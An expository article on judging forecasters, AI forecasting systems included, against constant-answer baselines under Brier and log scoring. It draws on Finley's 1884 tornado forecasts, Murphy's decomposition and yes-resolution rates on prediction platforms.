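# Constant-answer baselines for judging AI forecasters and AI milestone predictions

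## By-date questions, probability scores and the constant answer

A by-date question is a yes/no question about whether a stated event will happen before a stated deadline, such as "Will an AI system reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad before the end of 2025?" In early 2025, a careful forecaster could have read about how AI systems had done on earlier olympiad problems, asked a few people who train them, and answered 60%. A forecaster with less time could have answered 50%, as people often do when they have no idea. A third could have answered 0%, because most things people predict will happen by a certain date do not.

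The 0% was wrong. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 olympiad, enough for gold, so the question resolves (is settled) as yes. But the principle behind the 0% has some merit. The website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), logs prominent public predictions about AI and grades them. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the olympiad medal had come true. The four misses were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Somebody who answered 0% to all five without reading them would have been right about four. Five predictions picked by one website are a small sample, but they raise the question of how much credit a forecaster deserves for being right.

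A constant answer gives every question the same probability. The three most important constants are "always no", which is 0%, the coin-flip answer, which is 50%, and the base-rate answer. The base rate is the share of questions in a stated set that resolve yes. One in five of the Ledger's settled predictions resolved yes, so the base-rate answer for each of them is 20%. Forecasters can't know that share exactly until the questions resolve, so to use it in advance they have to estimate it from older questions.

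### Who answers such questions

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people enter probabilities for public questions, and the site combines them into a crowd forecast. In a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed sum if the question resolves yes. If that sum is a dollar, a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. These markets were a niche interest until recently. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) dates their growth into a multi-billion-dollar industry to 2026.

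An AI forecasting system is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside what Alexander calls a scaffold, a program that uses prompts and tools to take the model through a long research process. The best of these systems are now about as good as skilled people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a gap far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He cites a July announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI agents are statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its benchmark, ForecastBench.

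Results like these compare bots with people, but they do not by themselves show how much better either group forecasts than someone who never read the questions.

### Accuracy and the Brier score

The simplest way to grade a forecaster is accuracy, the share of questions the forecaster got right. *Hindcast* (2026), which replays past prediction markets to test language models, counts any probability above 50% as a yes and anything else as a no, and checks the result against the outcome. This discards a lot of information. Li, Li and Cong point out in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) that 0.55 and 0.95 are the same yes/no prediction but express very different confidence.

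For by-date questions, accuracy discards more useful information below 50% than above it. It treats a 3% forecast for a far-fetched event and a 45% forecast for a plausible one both as "no". If few events in the set have a better than even chance, an excellent forecaster may never go above 50%, and will then have the same accuracy as someone who always answers "no".

A probability score uses the number itself. The usual one is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

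BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if that question resolves yes and 0 if it resolves no. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. (Brier's original 1950 version adds up the error on both outcomes, so its figures for yes/no questions are twice as large.)

Two of the Ledger's predictions were the olympiad medal, which resolved yes, and AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which resolved no. If the careful forecaster gave them 60% and 5%, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.0025, and the Brier score, which is their mean, is about 0.08. The coin-flip answer is off by 0.5 both times and scores 0.25, as it does on any set of questions. Always no has a squared error of 1 on the first question and 0 on the second, so it scores 0.5, by far the worst of the three. On all five of the Ledger's settled predictions, though,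 always no scores 0.20 and beats the coin flip, because only one of the five resolved yes.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a person who wants the lowest possible loss has a reason to state their true belief. The Brier score has this property because it squares the distance between forecast and outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 60% chance. Reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.24. Reporting 80% helps if the event happens but hurts more if it doesn't, and the expected score rises to 0.28. At 100% it is 0.40. If the distance were not squared, the same forecaster would expect 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%, and so would have a reason to exaggerate. The log score, the other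 common proper rule, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

A proper scoring rule removes the reason to misreport, but an ignorant forecaster can still score well. Li and colleagues note that a constant forecast can already perform well when outcomes are lopsided. Meteorologists argued about this in 1884, before anyone in their field was issuing numerical probabilities.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

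Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began an experimental program of tornado forecasts in the spring of 1884. The standard account is Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*. Twice a day from March to May, Finley studied the latest weather maps and declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes. Each forecast was in effect the answer to a by-date question with a very near deadline: will a tornado appear in this district within the next eight hours? (For some of the May forecasts it was sixteen.) Finley published the results that July. Pooled, they come to this:

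| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. According to Murphy, Finley's paper gave percentages by district and month but made no claims about them and contained no table of this kind. People still sometimes retell the 96.6% figure as a boast.

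Within weeks, someone signing only as "G" objected in a letter to *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95% (quoted in Beh, 2024, *Looking Into the i of the Storm*). In September the geologist G. K. Gilbert calculated that predicting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions in Finley's own forecasts would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Beh suspects that "G" was Gilbert, but has found nothing to confirm it. Gilbert complained that Finley had counted forecasts of a rare event and forecasts of its absence as if they were equally hard. He also called the forecasts "encouraging progress", in a passage that Halbert (2021) reprints in *Library Series*.

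It is easy to see where the lost points went. Compared with always no, each "tornado" forecast gains a point when a tornado comes and loses one when it doesn't. Finley gained 28 and lost 72, which leaves him 44 behind. To beat always no on accuracy, more than half of his "tornado" forecasts had to come true. Breaking the counts down by period gives a less one-sided picture than the total:

| Period | "Tornado" forecasts | Correct | Finley's accuracy | Accuracy of always no |
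|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8 hours | 43 | 6 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8 hours | 25 | 11 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8 hours | 10 | 8 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16 hours | 22 | 3 | 95.2% | 98.1% |

Gilbert wrote that the uniform forecast did better in every published period. On the pooled counts, it did better in three out of four. The exception is the eight-hour forecasts for May, in which Finley predicted ten tornadoes and was right about eight. Gilbert may have used Finley's averages over districts, which could differ a little from the pooled figures. Still, ten predictions are very few, and the overall objection stands.

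Some of the 72 false alarms may also have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody was there to report. Finley warned that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the districts properly.

### The measures proposed in reply

Gilbert offered two replacements for the percentage. The first ignores the easy cases and divides the 28 hits by the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, one occurred, or both, giving 0.228. The second also removes the hits expected by luck. If Finley had made 100 "tornado" forecasts at random over 2,803 occasions, 51 of which had tornadoes, he could have expected 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Subtracting those from both the numerator and the denominator gives 0.216.

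The philosopher C. S. Peirce answered in November with a thought experiment. He imagined that an infallible witness answers some of the questions and a witness who knows nothing answers the rest at random, and he asked what share the infallible witness must have answered to produce Finley's table. That share is the fraction of tornadoes that Finley forecast (28 of 51) minus the fraction of quiet occasions on which he raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752), or 0.523. Early the next year, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle multiplied Peirce's figure by a second difference, how often a tornado followed a "tornado" forecast (28%) minus how often one followed a "no tornado" forecast (0.9%), and got 0.142.

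The same 2,803 forecasts score 97%, 52%, 23%, 22% or 14%, depending on the measure. Always answering no scores 98% on Finley's measure and zero on Gilbert's two and on Peirce's. It has no score on Doolittle's, which involves dividing by the number of "tornado" forecasts. Doolittle came to distrust all attempts to repair the percentage. He wrote in 1888 that taking chance out of such mixed figures "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen preferred to look at what followed each kind of forecast. Finley does well on this comparison, because tornadoes were about 33 times as frequent after he forecast one as after he did not. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, tested the table statistically and concluded that the forecasts had some real skill, though not necessarily any practical value.

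Finley's forecasts contained real information but lost to a constant answer, partly because he had to say yes or no. A 28% chance of a tornado is well worth a warning, but under accuracy the right response to it is "no tornado". If he had said 28% where he wrote "tornado" and 0.85% where he wrote "no tornado", his Brier score would have been 0.0153, against 0.0182 for always no and 0.0179 for the base-rate answer of 1.8%. If his actual forecasts count as 100% and 0%, he scores 0.0339 and loses to both. The 28% and 0.85% come from hindsight, which improves his score somewhat, but the base-rate answer has the same advantage. The improvement over the base-rate answer is 14.2%, the same as Doolittle's number, because Doolittle's measure is, as Murphy notes, the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

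### The no-information reference

Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle disagreed about the formula, but all three compared Finley with someone who had no information about the particular day and district. This no-information reference does not have to be a constant "no". Gilbert's correction for luck uses random guesses. In 1889 the meteorologist H. H. Clayton proposed that weather forecasts begin to have value only where they do better than well-known facts about the local climate, which is in effect a base rate from past years. Meteorologists now reserve "skill" for accuracy relative to such a reference. Li and colleagues apply the idea to language models when they ask whether a model improves on a forecast that ignores the content of every question.

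A score is very hard to interpret without a reference like this. Always answering no on Finley's tornadoes scores 0.0182, less than a tenth of the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and a reader who saw only those two numbers would think an expert had earned the lower one.

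## How constant answers score under the Brier and log rules

The Brier score of a constant answer depends only on the constant and the share of questions that resolve yes. Finley's forecasts therefore had no effect on the 0.0182 for always no or the 0.25 for the coin flip.

Call the constant c and the share b. Each question that resolves yes costs (1 − c)², and each question that resolves no costs c², so the mean is

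BS(c) = b(1 − c)² + (1 − b)c²

Multiplying this out gives b − 2bc + c², which is the same as

BS(c) = b(1 − b) + (c − b)²

The term b(1 − b) depends only on how the questions turned out, so no choice of constant can reduce it. The other term is the squared difference between the constant and the base rate, which is zero when they are equal.

Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, derives the same expression for a single event. If the event has probability p and the forecast is off by γ, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + γ². The two results match because scoring a constant on a set where 10% of questions resolve yes takes the same arithmetic as finding the expected score of one forecast for an event with a 10% chance. Under the Brier score or any other proper scoring rule, the best forecast for that event is 10%, so the best constant for the set is also 10%.

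Putting 0, 0.5 and b in place of c gives b for always no, 0.25 for the coin flip and b(1 − b) for the base-rate answer:

| Share resolving yes (b) | Always no | Coin flip | Base-rate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 34% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.2244 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Always answering no gets a better Brier score than always answering 50% only when fewer than one question in four resolves yes. When 34% resolve yes, always answering no is right about two times in three but still has the worse Brier score.

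Always answering no never scores better than always answering the base rate, b. Under the Brier rule, the gap is b², which is negligible when 1% of questions resolve yes (0.0001) and still small at 10% (0.01).

Forecasters who have to estimate the base rate b in advance don't need to be very accurate to beat always no. Any constant between zero and 2b is closer to b than 0% is, so it scores better. If 10% of questions resolve yes, a constant guess of 15% scores 0.0925. A constant guess of 20% scores 0.1, the same as always no, because, as Machete points out, the Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike.

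*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the score, gives a similar example with ten forecasts of rain, where it rained three times. On the scale used here, which is half of Brier's, a constant 30% scores 0.21, and a constant 20%, standing in for a long-run climate record, scores 0.22. Always answering no scores 0.30. The real forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.095. Brier saw the difference between 0.22 and 0.21 as credit for recognizing that the period was wetter than normal, even if the forecaster could not tell one occasion from another. A base-rate answer calculated after the outcomes are known gets that credit without any forecasting skill.

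Brier advised a forecaster with no skill to give the climatological probability every time rather than always forecast the most common outcome.

### One hundred questions

Suppose that 10 out of 100 by-date questions resolve yes. Always no scores 0.10, the base-rate answer 0.09 and the coin flip 0.25.

Now suppose a forecaster reads the 100 questions and gives 40% to each of the 20 that look promising and 2.5% to each of the other 80. Eight of the 20 resolve yes, and so do two of the 80, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The squared errors add up to 8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4² = 4.8 for the promising questions and 2 × 0.975² + 78 × 0.025² = 1.95 for the rest. Dividing the total of 6.75 by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.0675.

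This forecaster found eight of the ten events in a fifth of the questions, which is impressive, but its Brier score of 0.0675 beats always no by only 0.0325. It beats the coin flip's 0.25 by 0.1825, and the base-rate answer gains 0.16 of that, or 88%, without anyone reading the questions. The forecaster and always no tie at 90% accuracy.

### Calibration error and discrimination

Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's forecasts, found a way to separate what this forecaster knows from what any constant can achieve. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the Brier score into three terms:

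Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty

To calculate them, sort the questions into groups that received the same probability. If group k has nₖ of the N questions, pₖ is the probability they received and fₖ is the share of them that resolved yes, then

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − pₖ)²

discrimination = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)²

outcome uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Calibration error (Murphy's "reliability") is zero if events given a 40% probability happen 40% of the time, and likewise for every other probability used. Discrimination (Murphy's "resolution") is large if the share of events that happen differs widely between groups given different probabilities. It is subtracted because it improves the score.

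Someone who gives a constant answer puts all the questions in one group. The share of yes in that group is b, so discrimination is (b − b)², which is zero whatever the constant is. The formula for constants is just Murphy's decomposition with the middle term missing. On the 100 questions the terms are as follows:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
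|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Coin flip | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Base-rate answer | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 40% on 20 questions, 2.5% on 80 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| 70% on 20 questions, 20% on 80 | 0.0425 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The last row shows a second forecaster, who picks the same 20 questions but says 70% where 40% would have been right and 20% where 2.5% would have been. This forecaster is as good as the calibrated one at telling which events are likelier, but scores worse than always answering no. A forecaster beats the base-rate answer only if their discrimination is greater than their calibration error. Always answering no is slightly easier to beat, because it has a calibration error of its own.

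Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that each term is also a difference between scores. Replacing every forecast with the share of yes in its group turns 70% into 40% and 20% into 2.5%, which lowers the second forecaster's score from 0.11 to 0.0675. The drop of 0.0425 is the calibration error, and the remaining gap between 0.0675 and the base-rate answer's 0.09 is the discrimination. Losing to always no can therefore be fixable, since anyone can correct the forecasts if the forecaster's record is long enough and the bias in it is stable. The same correction can at best turn a constant answer into the base-rate answer.

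A forecaster can also have zero discrimination without giving a constant answer. Siegert uses the word "uninformed" for anyone whose high and low forecasts come true equally often. Suppose somebody gives 5% to half of the 100 questions and 15% to the other half, and five in each half resolve yes. The variation in the forecasts doesn't help identify which questions will resolve yes, and the Brier score is 0.0925. That still beats always answering no, because both forecasts are close to the 10% base rate.

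The decomposition can mislead when applied to real forecasts. If every question gets a slightly different probability, each group contains one question, and its share of yes is either 0% or 100%. The formula then gives the highest possible discrimination, 0.09 in this example, even if the forecaster chose the probabilities at random. The usual remedy is to pool nearby forecasts into bins, which has the smaller drawback that the three terms may no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

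Li and colleagues report the three terms for Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, on prediction-market questions that resolved after mid-2025. Calibration error was 0.012, discrimination 0.034 and outcome uncertainty 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. That is almost three times the calibrated forecaster's 0.0675, but the ratio doesn't measure their relative skill because the two scores come from different sets of questions. The base-rate answer scores 0.215 on Claude Opus's set and 0.09 on the calibrated forecaster's. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

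Skill scores are meant to get around this by expressing a forecaster's lead over a reference as a share of the reference's error. Against the base-rate answer, the calibrated forecaster's skill score is (0.09 − 0.0675) / 0.09 = 25%, and the model's is about 10%. But skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Murphy showed that for the Brier score, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

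### The log score and the cost of saying 0%

Under the Brier score, always no can lose at most one point per question. The log score has no such limit. The loss on each question is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 40% costs −ln 0.4 = 0.92 if the event happens and −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if it doesn't. For a constant c the mean loss is

L(c) = −b ln c − (1 − b) ln(1 − c)

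Under the log rule, a constant answer of 50% always receives a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69. An answer of 0% receives no penalty if the question resolves no and an infinite penalty if it resolves yes. Merkle and Steyvers point out in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that after one wrong forecast of 0% or 100%, the average penalty stays infinite.

With 100 questions, a wrong 0% is hard to avoid. If the questions are independent and each has a 10% chance of resolving yes, the probability that all of them resolve no is about 0.003%. Even if each has only a 1% chance, there is a 63% probability of at least one yes. Anyone who wants to play always no under the log score therefore has to pick a number slightly above zero, and the choice makes a big difference. Here are the 100 questions again, with ten yeses, under both rules:

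| Forecasts | Brier score | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on 20 questions, 2.5% on 80 | 0.0675 | 0.23 |
| Base-rate answer (10%) | 0.0900 | 0.33 |
| 70% on 20 questions, 20% on 80 | 0.1100 | 0.38 |
| Constant 1% | 0.0981 | 0.47 |
| Constant 0.1% | 0.0998 | 0.69 |
| Coin flip (50%) | 0.2500 | 0.69 |
| Constant 0.01% | 0.1000 | 0.92 |
| Constant 0% | 0.1000 | infinite |

The Brier score hardly changes when the constant answer drops from 1% to 0%. The log loss roughly doubles between 1% and 0.01%, and at 0.1% it is already about the same as for a constant answer of 50%. Lowering the answer from 1% to 0.1% reduces the log loss by about 0.009 on each of the 90 questions that resolve no, or 0.8 in total, but increases it by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, on each of the ten that resolve yes, or 23 in total. Each further division by ten adds another 23 on the yes questions and removes even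 less on the no questions.

An "always no" forecast beats the coin flip only if few enough questions resolve yes, and that limit also depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the limit is close to 25% of questions whether the constant is 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. Under the log score, it is about 15% for a constant of 1%, 10% for 0.1%, and 7.5% for 0.01%.

According to *Scoring Rules*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, all of Metaculus's scores are types of log score, so a bot forecasting there has a good reason to avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%.

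The log rule's infinite penalty makes more sense in terms of betting. Suppose a gambler divides all their money between yes and no on every question, in proportion to the probabilities they state. They lose the money on the wrong side, and the money on the right side pays out according to the odds. The log score measures how fast the gambler's wealth grows or shrinks. A gambler who always says 0% puts nothing on yes, so the first yes leaves them with no money for the next question.

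### Why two proper rules disagree

Both rules are proper, so 10% is the best constant for the 100 questions under either one. But being proper doesn't determine how quickly the score gets worse as the constant moves away from 10%, or whether it gets worse at the same rate in both directions.

Constant forecasts of 0% and 20% are both ten percentage points from a base rate of 10%, and both have a Brier score of 0.10. Under the log rule, the penalty is 0.36 for the 20% forecast and infinite for the 0% forecast. Machete proves that when two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount, the log score is better for the one that is less confident in the likelier outcome. When most questions resolve no, a constant 0% is the most confident possible forecast of the likelier outcome.

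People who rely on the same forecast may have different thresholds for acting on it. One might take precautions at 1% while another waits for 50%, depending on how bad each kind of mistake would be for them. Gneiting and Raftery discuss how any proper score for yes/no questions is equivalent to adding up the losses from all these people's decisions, with some weight on each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold q by 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 1,001 at 0.1%.

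Changing a forecast from 1% to 0% affects only the people whose thresholds lie between those two numbers. Under the Brier score, these people have 1% of the total weight, so the change hardly affects the score. Under the log score, the weights rise so steeply near zero that the same group has infinite weight.

Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that on a single question with only two possible outcomes, the rules always rank forecasters in the same order, since whoever gave the higher probability to what happened scores better under both. The rankings can differ when scores are averaged over several questions, because the rules differ in how many small gains make up for one large loss. In the table above, the forecaster who said 70% and 20% loses to a constant 1% on the Brier score, 0.11 to 0.098, but wins on the log score,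 0.38 to 0.47. The constant does better on the 80 unpromising questions under either rule, but the log score penalizes it much more for the eight yeses among the other 20. For each of those, the constant's penalty is 4.6 and the forecaster's is 0.36.

Real forecasters can also rank differently under the two rules. Merkle and Steyvers used both to rank ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes/no questions about world events. The rank correlation was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. One person, who made extreme forecasts and got some wrong, came third on the Brier score and last on the log score. Ten people are too few to show how often this happens, and earlier researchers had generally found that the common rules lead to similar rankings. But the difference comes from extreme forecasts, which are the only kind the always-no baseline gives.

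### Which rule to believe

Researchers disagree about whether the log score's severity is desirable. Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, argues that the log score is the only measure that is additive, strictly proper and dependent only on what was observed. Selten, an economist whose work Bickel summarizes, wanted the expected loss from stating one probability when another is true to stay the same if the two are swapped. The Brier score has this symmetry, but the log score does not. Saying 0% about an event with a 10% chance adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, and so does saying 10% about an event that cannot happen. Under the log score, the first error adds infinity and the second adds 0.105.

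Under the log rule, a constant answer of 0% receives an infinite loss if any event happens. This is at least consistent if the forecaster means that the events are impossible, since one yes refutes that claim. The loss is disproportionate if 0% is shorthand for "these things rarely happen", but a forecaster who meant that could have written 2% and avoided an infinite loss.

Other strictly proper rules can also give different results from the Brier and log scores. Merkle and Steyvers compared each of 624 forecasters with the average forecast on the questions that forecaster had chosen to answer. A yes on these questions meant a change from the status quo, as it usually does on by-date questions. The average beat 519 of the 624 (83%) under the Brier score, and a similar proportion under the log score. It beat only 333 (53%) under another strictly proper rule, which puts most of its weight on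 low probabilities and heavily penalizes a low forecast when the event happens. The average had been good at predicting that nothing would change, but it made some bad forecasts when something did. Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend that rule for general use, partly because it gives nearly the same score to every forecast above about 70%.

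## Why most by-date questions resolve no

Tornadoes occurred in very few of the periods Finley forecast, because tornadoes are rare and each period lasted only eight hours. Deadlines also make questions about wars or AI more likely to resolve no, though the effect is usually weaker. The way people choose and word their questions makes no more likely still.

### The constant-hazard model

Suppose that an event is equally likely to happen at any moment until it happens. If its rate is λ per year, the probability that it happens within T years is

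p = 1 − exp(−λT)

This is the constant-hazard model. A year without the event is 365 days in a row without it. If the chance on each day is λ/365, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λ/365) multiplied by itself 365 times, which is almost exactly exp(−λ). For events with three different rates, the probabilities are:

| Rate | One month | One year | Three years | Ten years | Always no beats the coin flip for deadlines under |
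|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year | 0.2% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 18% | 14 years |
| 0.1 a year | 0.8% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 a year | 4.1% | 39% | 78% | 99% | 7 months |

The last column uses the Brier score, so it shows when p reaches 25%, at T = 0.288/λ. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the event only becomes more likely than not after 6.9 years. For deadlines between 2.9 and 6.9 years, someone who answers 0% will probably be right but still has a worse expected score than someone who answers 50%.

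Forecasts should also fall as the deadline gets closer. After t years without the event, T − t years are left, so the probability is 1 − exp(−λ(T − t)). At a rate of 0.1 a year, a one-year question should start at 9.5%, drop to 4.9% after six months and reach 0.8% with a month left, even if there has been no news. A one-year question that starts at 60% should be at 37% after six months and 7% with a month left.

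Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, give an example from Polymarket. On January 30, 2026, traders put the chance of a US strike on Iran by February 28 at about 60%. That fell to 20% by February 21 and 7% the day before the strike. If the 60% was right and the daily chance of a strike stayed constant, the chance would have been about 20% on February 21 and 3% to 6% with a day or two left. So the fall doesn't show that traders had stopped expecting a strike. On February 21 they still gave a 75% chance of one by December 31. The strike came on February 28, and both questions resolved yes.

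Fan and colleagues also tested the model on 282 groups of geopolitical questions, each about one event with several deadlines. They took the market's probability that the event would happen by the last deadline and spread it over the remaining days at a constant daily chance. The actual market prices predicted the date only slightly better than this model did, lowering the log loss for timing by 9%, with an uncertainty range from −7% to 26%.

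### Where the model fails

The model is wrong for scheduled events. No matter how long people have waited for an election, it has almost no chance of happening the week before polling day.

A constant rate also fits poorly when it is used for many different events. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, rejected a constant rate for a mixed set of 57 recent Polymarket questions, but not for the 22 about formal regulatory decisions. Mixing could explain this, because events with high rates tend to happen first, which lowers the average rate of those left. Suppose half of a set of events have a rate of 0.19 a year and half have 0.01, averaging 0.1. About 9% happen within a year, close to the figure for a single rate of 0.1, but only 47% happen within ten years, compared with 63% at the single rate.

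Estimating the rate only from questions that resolved yes badly overstates how often events happen, though it is a reasonable way to study when they happen if they do. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a companion paper that uses the constant rate as a simple starting assumption, fits the rate this way. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) does the same by averaging how long the events took and inverting the result. If the true rate is 0.1 a year and every deadline is one year away, the events that happen before the deadline take about half a year on average. Inverting that gives a rate of 2 a year, which is 20 times too high.

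### Which events people ask about

People usually write questions about whether something will change. An essay in Asterisk (2026) counts 2,821 markets on Polymarket and Kalshi that monitor risks, such as whether Pakistan will strike India by Friday, whether a US bank will fail by January 31, or whether the US will have 10,000 measles cases in 2026. A yes means that something has gone wrong, and in most weeks most of these events don't happen.

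There are so many unlikely events, though, that at least one usually happens. Polymarket sells bets that nothing on a list of unlikely events will happen. According to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*, traders gave only a 56% chance that nothing on the 2026 list would happen, and an event on each of two other lists had already happened.

People also tend not to ask about events that nobody expects. The Asterisk essay notes that a story must already be quite large to attract enough traders to make the market price useful. An event that gets its own market is therefore more likely to happen than a conceivable disaster picked at random.

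AI-written questions show the same selection. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents turn news articles and company forecasts into 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025. The deadlines were at most three months away, by the end of December, and 29.1% of the questions resolved yes. If all the events had one constant rate, it would be at least 1.4 a year, and three quarters of them would happen within a year. A random collection of possible events would happen much more slowly. The agents were told to reject trivial questions, so they picked events that had a real chance of meeting the deadline.

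Human question writers presumably do this too, asking about an airstrike by next Friday but a city on Mars by 2050. A later deadline makes any one event more likely, but questions with later deadlines don't necessarily resolve yes more often, because they are about different events.

### Split contests and swapped wording

Some of the lean towards no comes from splitting one contest into several yes/no questions, and it would exist however long people waited. Polymarket's listing for the 2024 presidential election had separate yes/no markets for Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and other candidates, and only one of them could resolve yes. In a contest with eight candidates and one winner, seven of the eight questions resolve no.

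Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, counted the traded markets in each Polymarket listing. The average is 2.41 overall, 4.13 in politics and 7.75 in weather. If every listing were a contest with exactly one winner, 24% of the politics markets and 13% of the weather markets would resolve yes. The real shares can be higher, because some listings group questions that can all resolve yes, or lower, because the winning outcome is sometimes not listed.

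Asking about the same event with several deadlines can raise or lower the share of questions that resolve no. A week before the strike on Iran, 25 Polymarket markets were still open on whether it would happen by various dates. The seven with deadlines before February 28 resolved no and the other 18 resolved yes, so an always-no forecaster would have been wrong 18 times because of one event.

The share of questions that resolve no also depends on their wording. "Will the ceasefire end by June?" and "Will the ceasefire last until June?" are the same question with yes and no swapped, so always answering no gets exactly one of them right. The second form seems to be rare. Fan and colleagues found only one negatively worded case among the 256 geopolitical events whose dates they looked up, and removed it. But adding the opposite of every question to a set would bring the base rate to exactly 50%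 without changing the events being forecast. A forecaster who understood the questions would do just as well as before, while always answering no would be wrong half the time.

### Measured yes shares

Polymarket's accuracy page, which Protos quotes, shows that 73.3% of all its resolved markets resolved no. Fan and colleagues found almost the same share, 74%, among Yes/No markets settled by September 2026.

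Other platforms have higher shares of yes resolutions. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, found that 34.0% of Metaculus questions outside question groups resolved yes. He describes almost all of them as by-date questions, so this is one of the more relevant figures. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, reports 38.1% for Kalshi. On PredictionBook, an older site where hobbyists wrote and settled their own questions, the share was about 41% in a sample that covered some of its users.

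On Manifold, where users create their own markets and trade in play money, the share of markets that resolve yes varies with the sample. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a blog post based on the site's public data, reports about 36%. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, found 41.9% in a random sample of markets about events outside the creator's own life. They also collected 6,150 markets in which people asked about themselves, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday, and 45.0% of those resolved yes. That share may be closer to half because people have some control over their own plans.

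| Platform | Sample | Resolved yes |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (Fan and colleagues) | Yes/No markets settled by September 2026 | 26% |
| Polymarket (Protos) | All resolved markets, by the platform's count | 26.7% |
| Machine-generated (Bosse and colleagues) | 1,499 questions, deadlines within about three months | 29.1% |
| Metaculus (Bosse and colleagues) | Yes/no questions | about 30% |
| Polymarket (Li and colleagues) | About 1,500 markets resolved after mid-2025, chosen to cover nine topics | about 32% |
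| Metaculus (Grilo) | 1,372 questions outside groups, up to April 2023 | 34.0% |
| Manifold (*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*) | Markets that lasted a week and had at least three traders | about 36% |
| Kalshi (Le) | 210,608 markets up to the end of 2025 | 38.1% |
| Polymarket (Le) | 124,881 sports, crypto and politics markets up to the end of 2025 | 40.4% |
| Manifold (Chen and colleagues) | 6,272 markets on outside events | 41.9% |

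The 32% comes from working backwards. The base-rate answer scores 0.216 on that sample, and b(1 − b) = 0.216 when b is about 32%. (It is also true at 68%, but that would be very unusual for Polymarket.)

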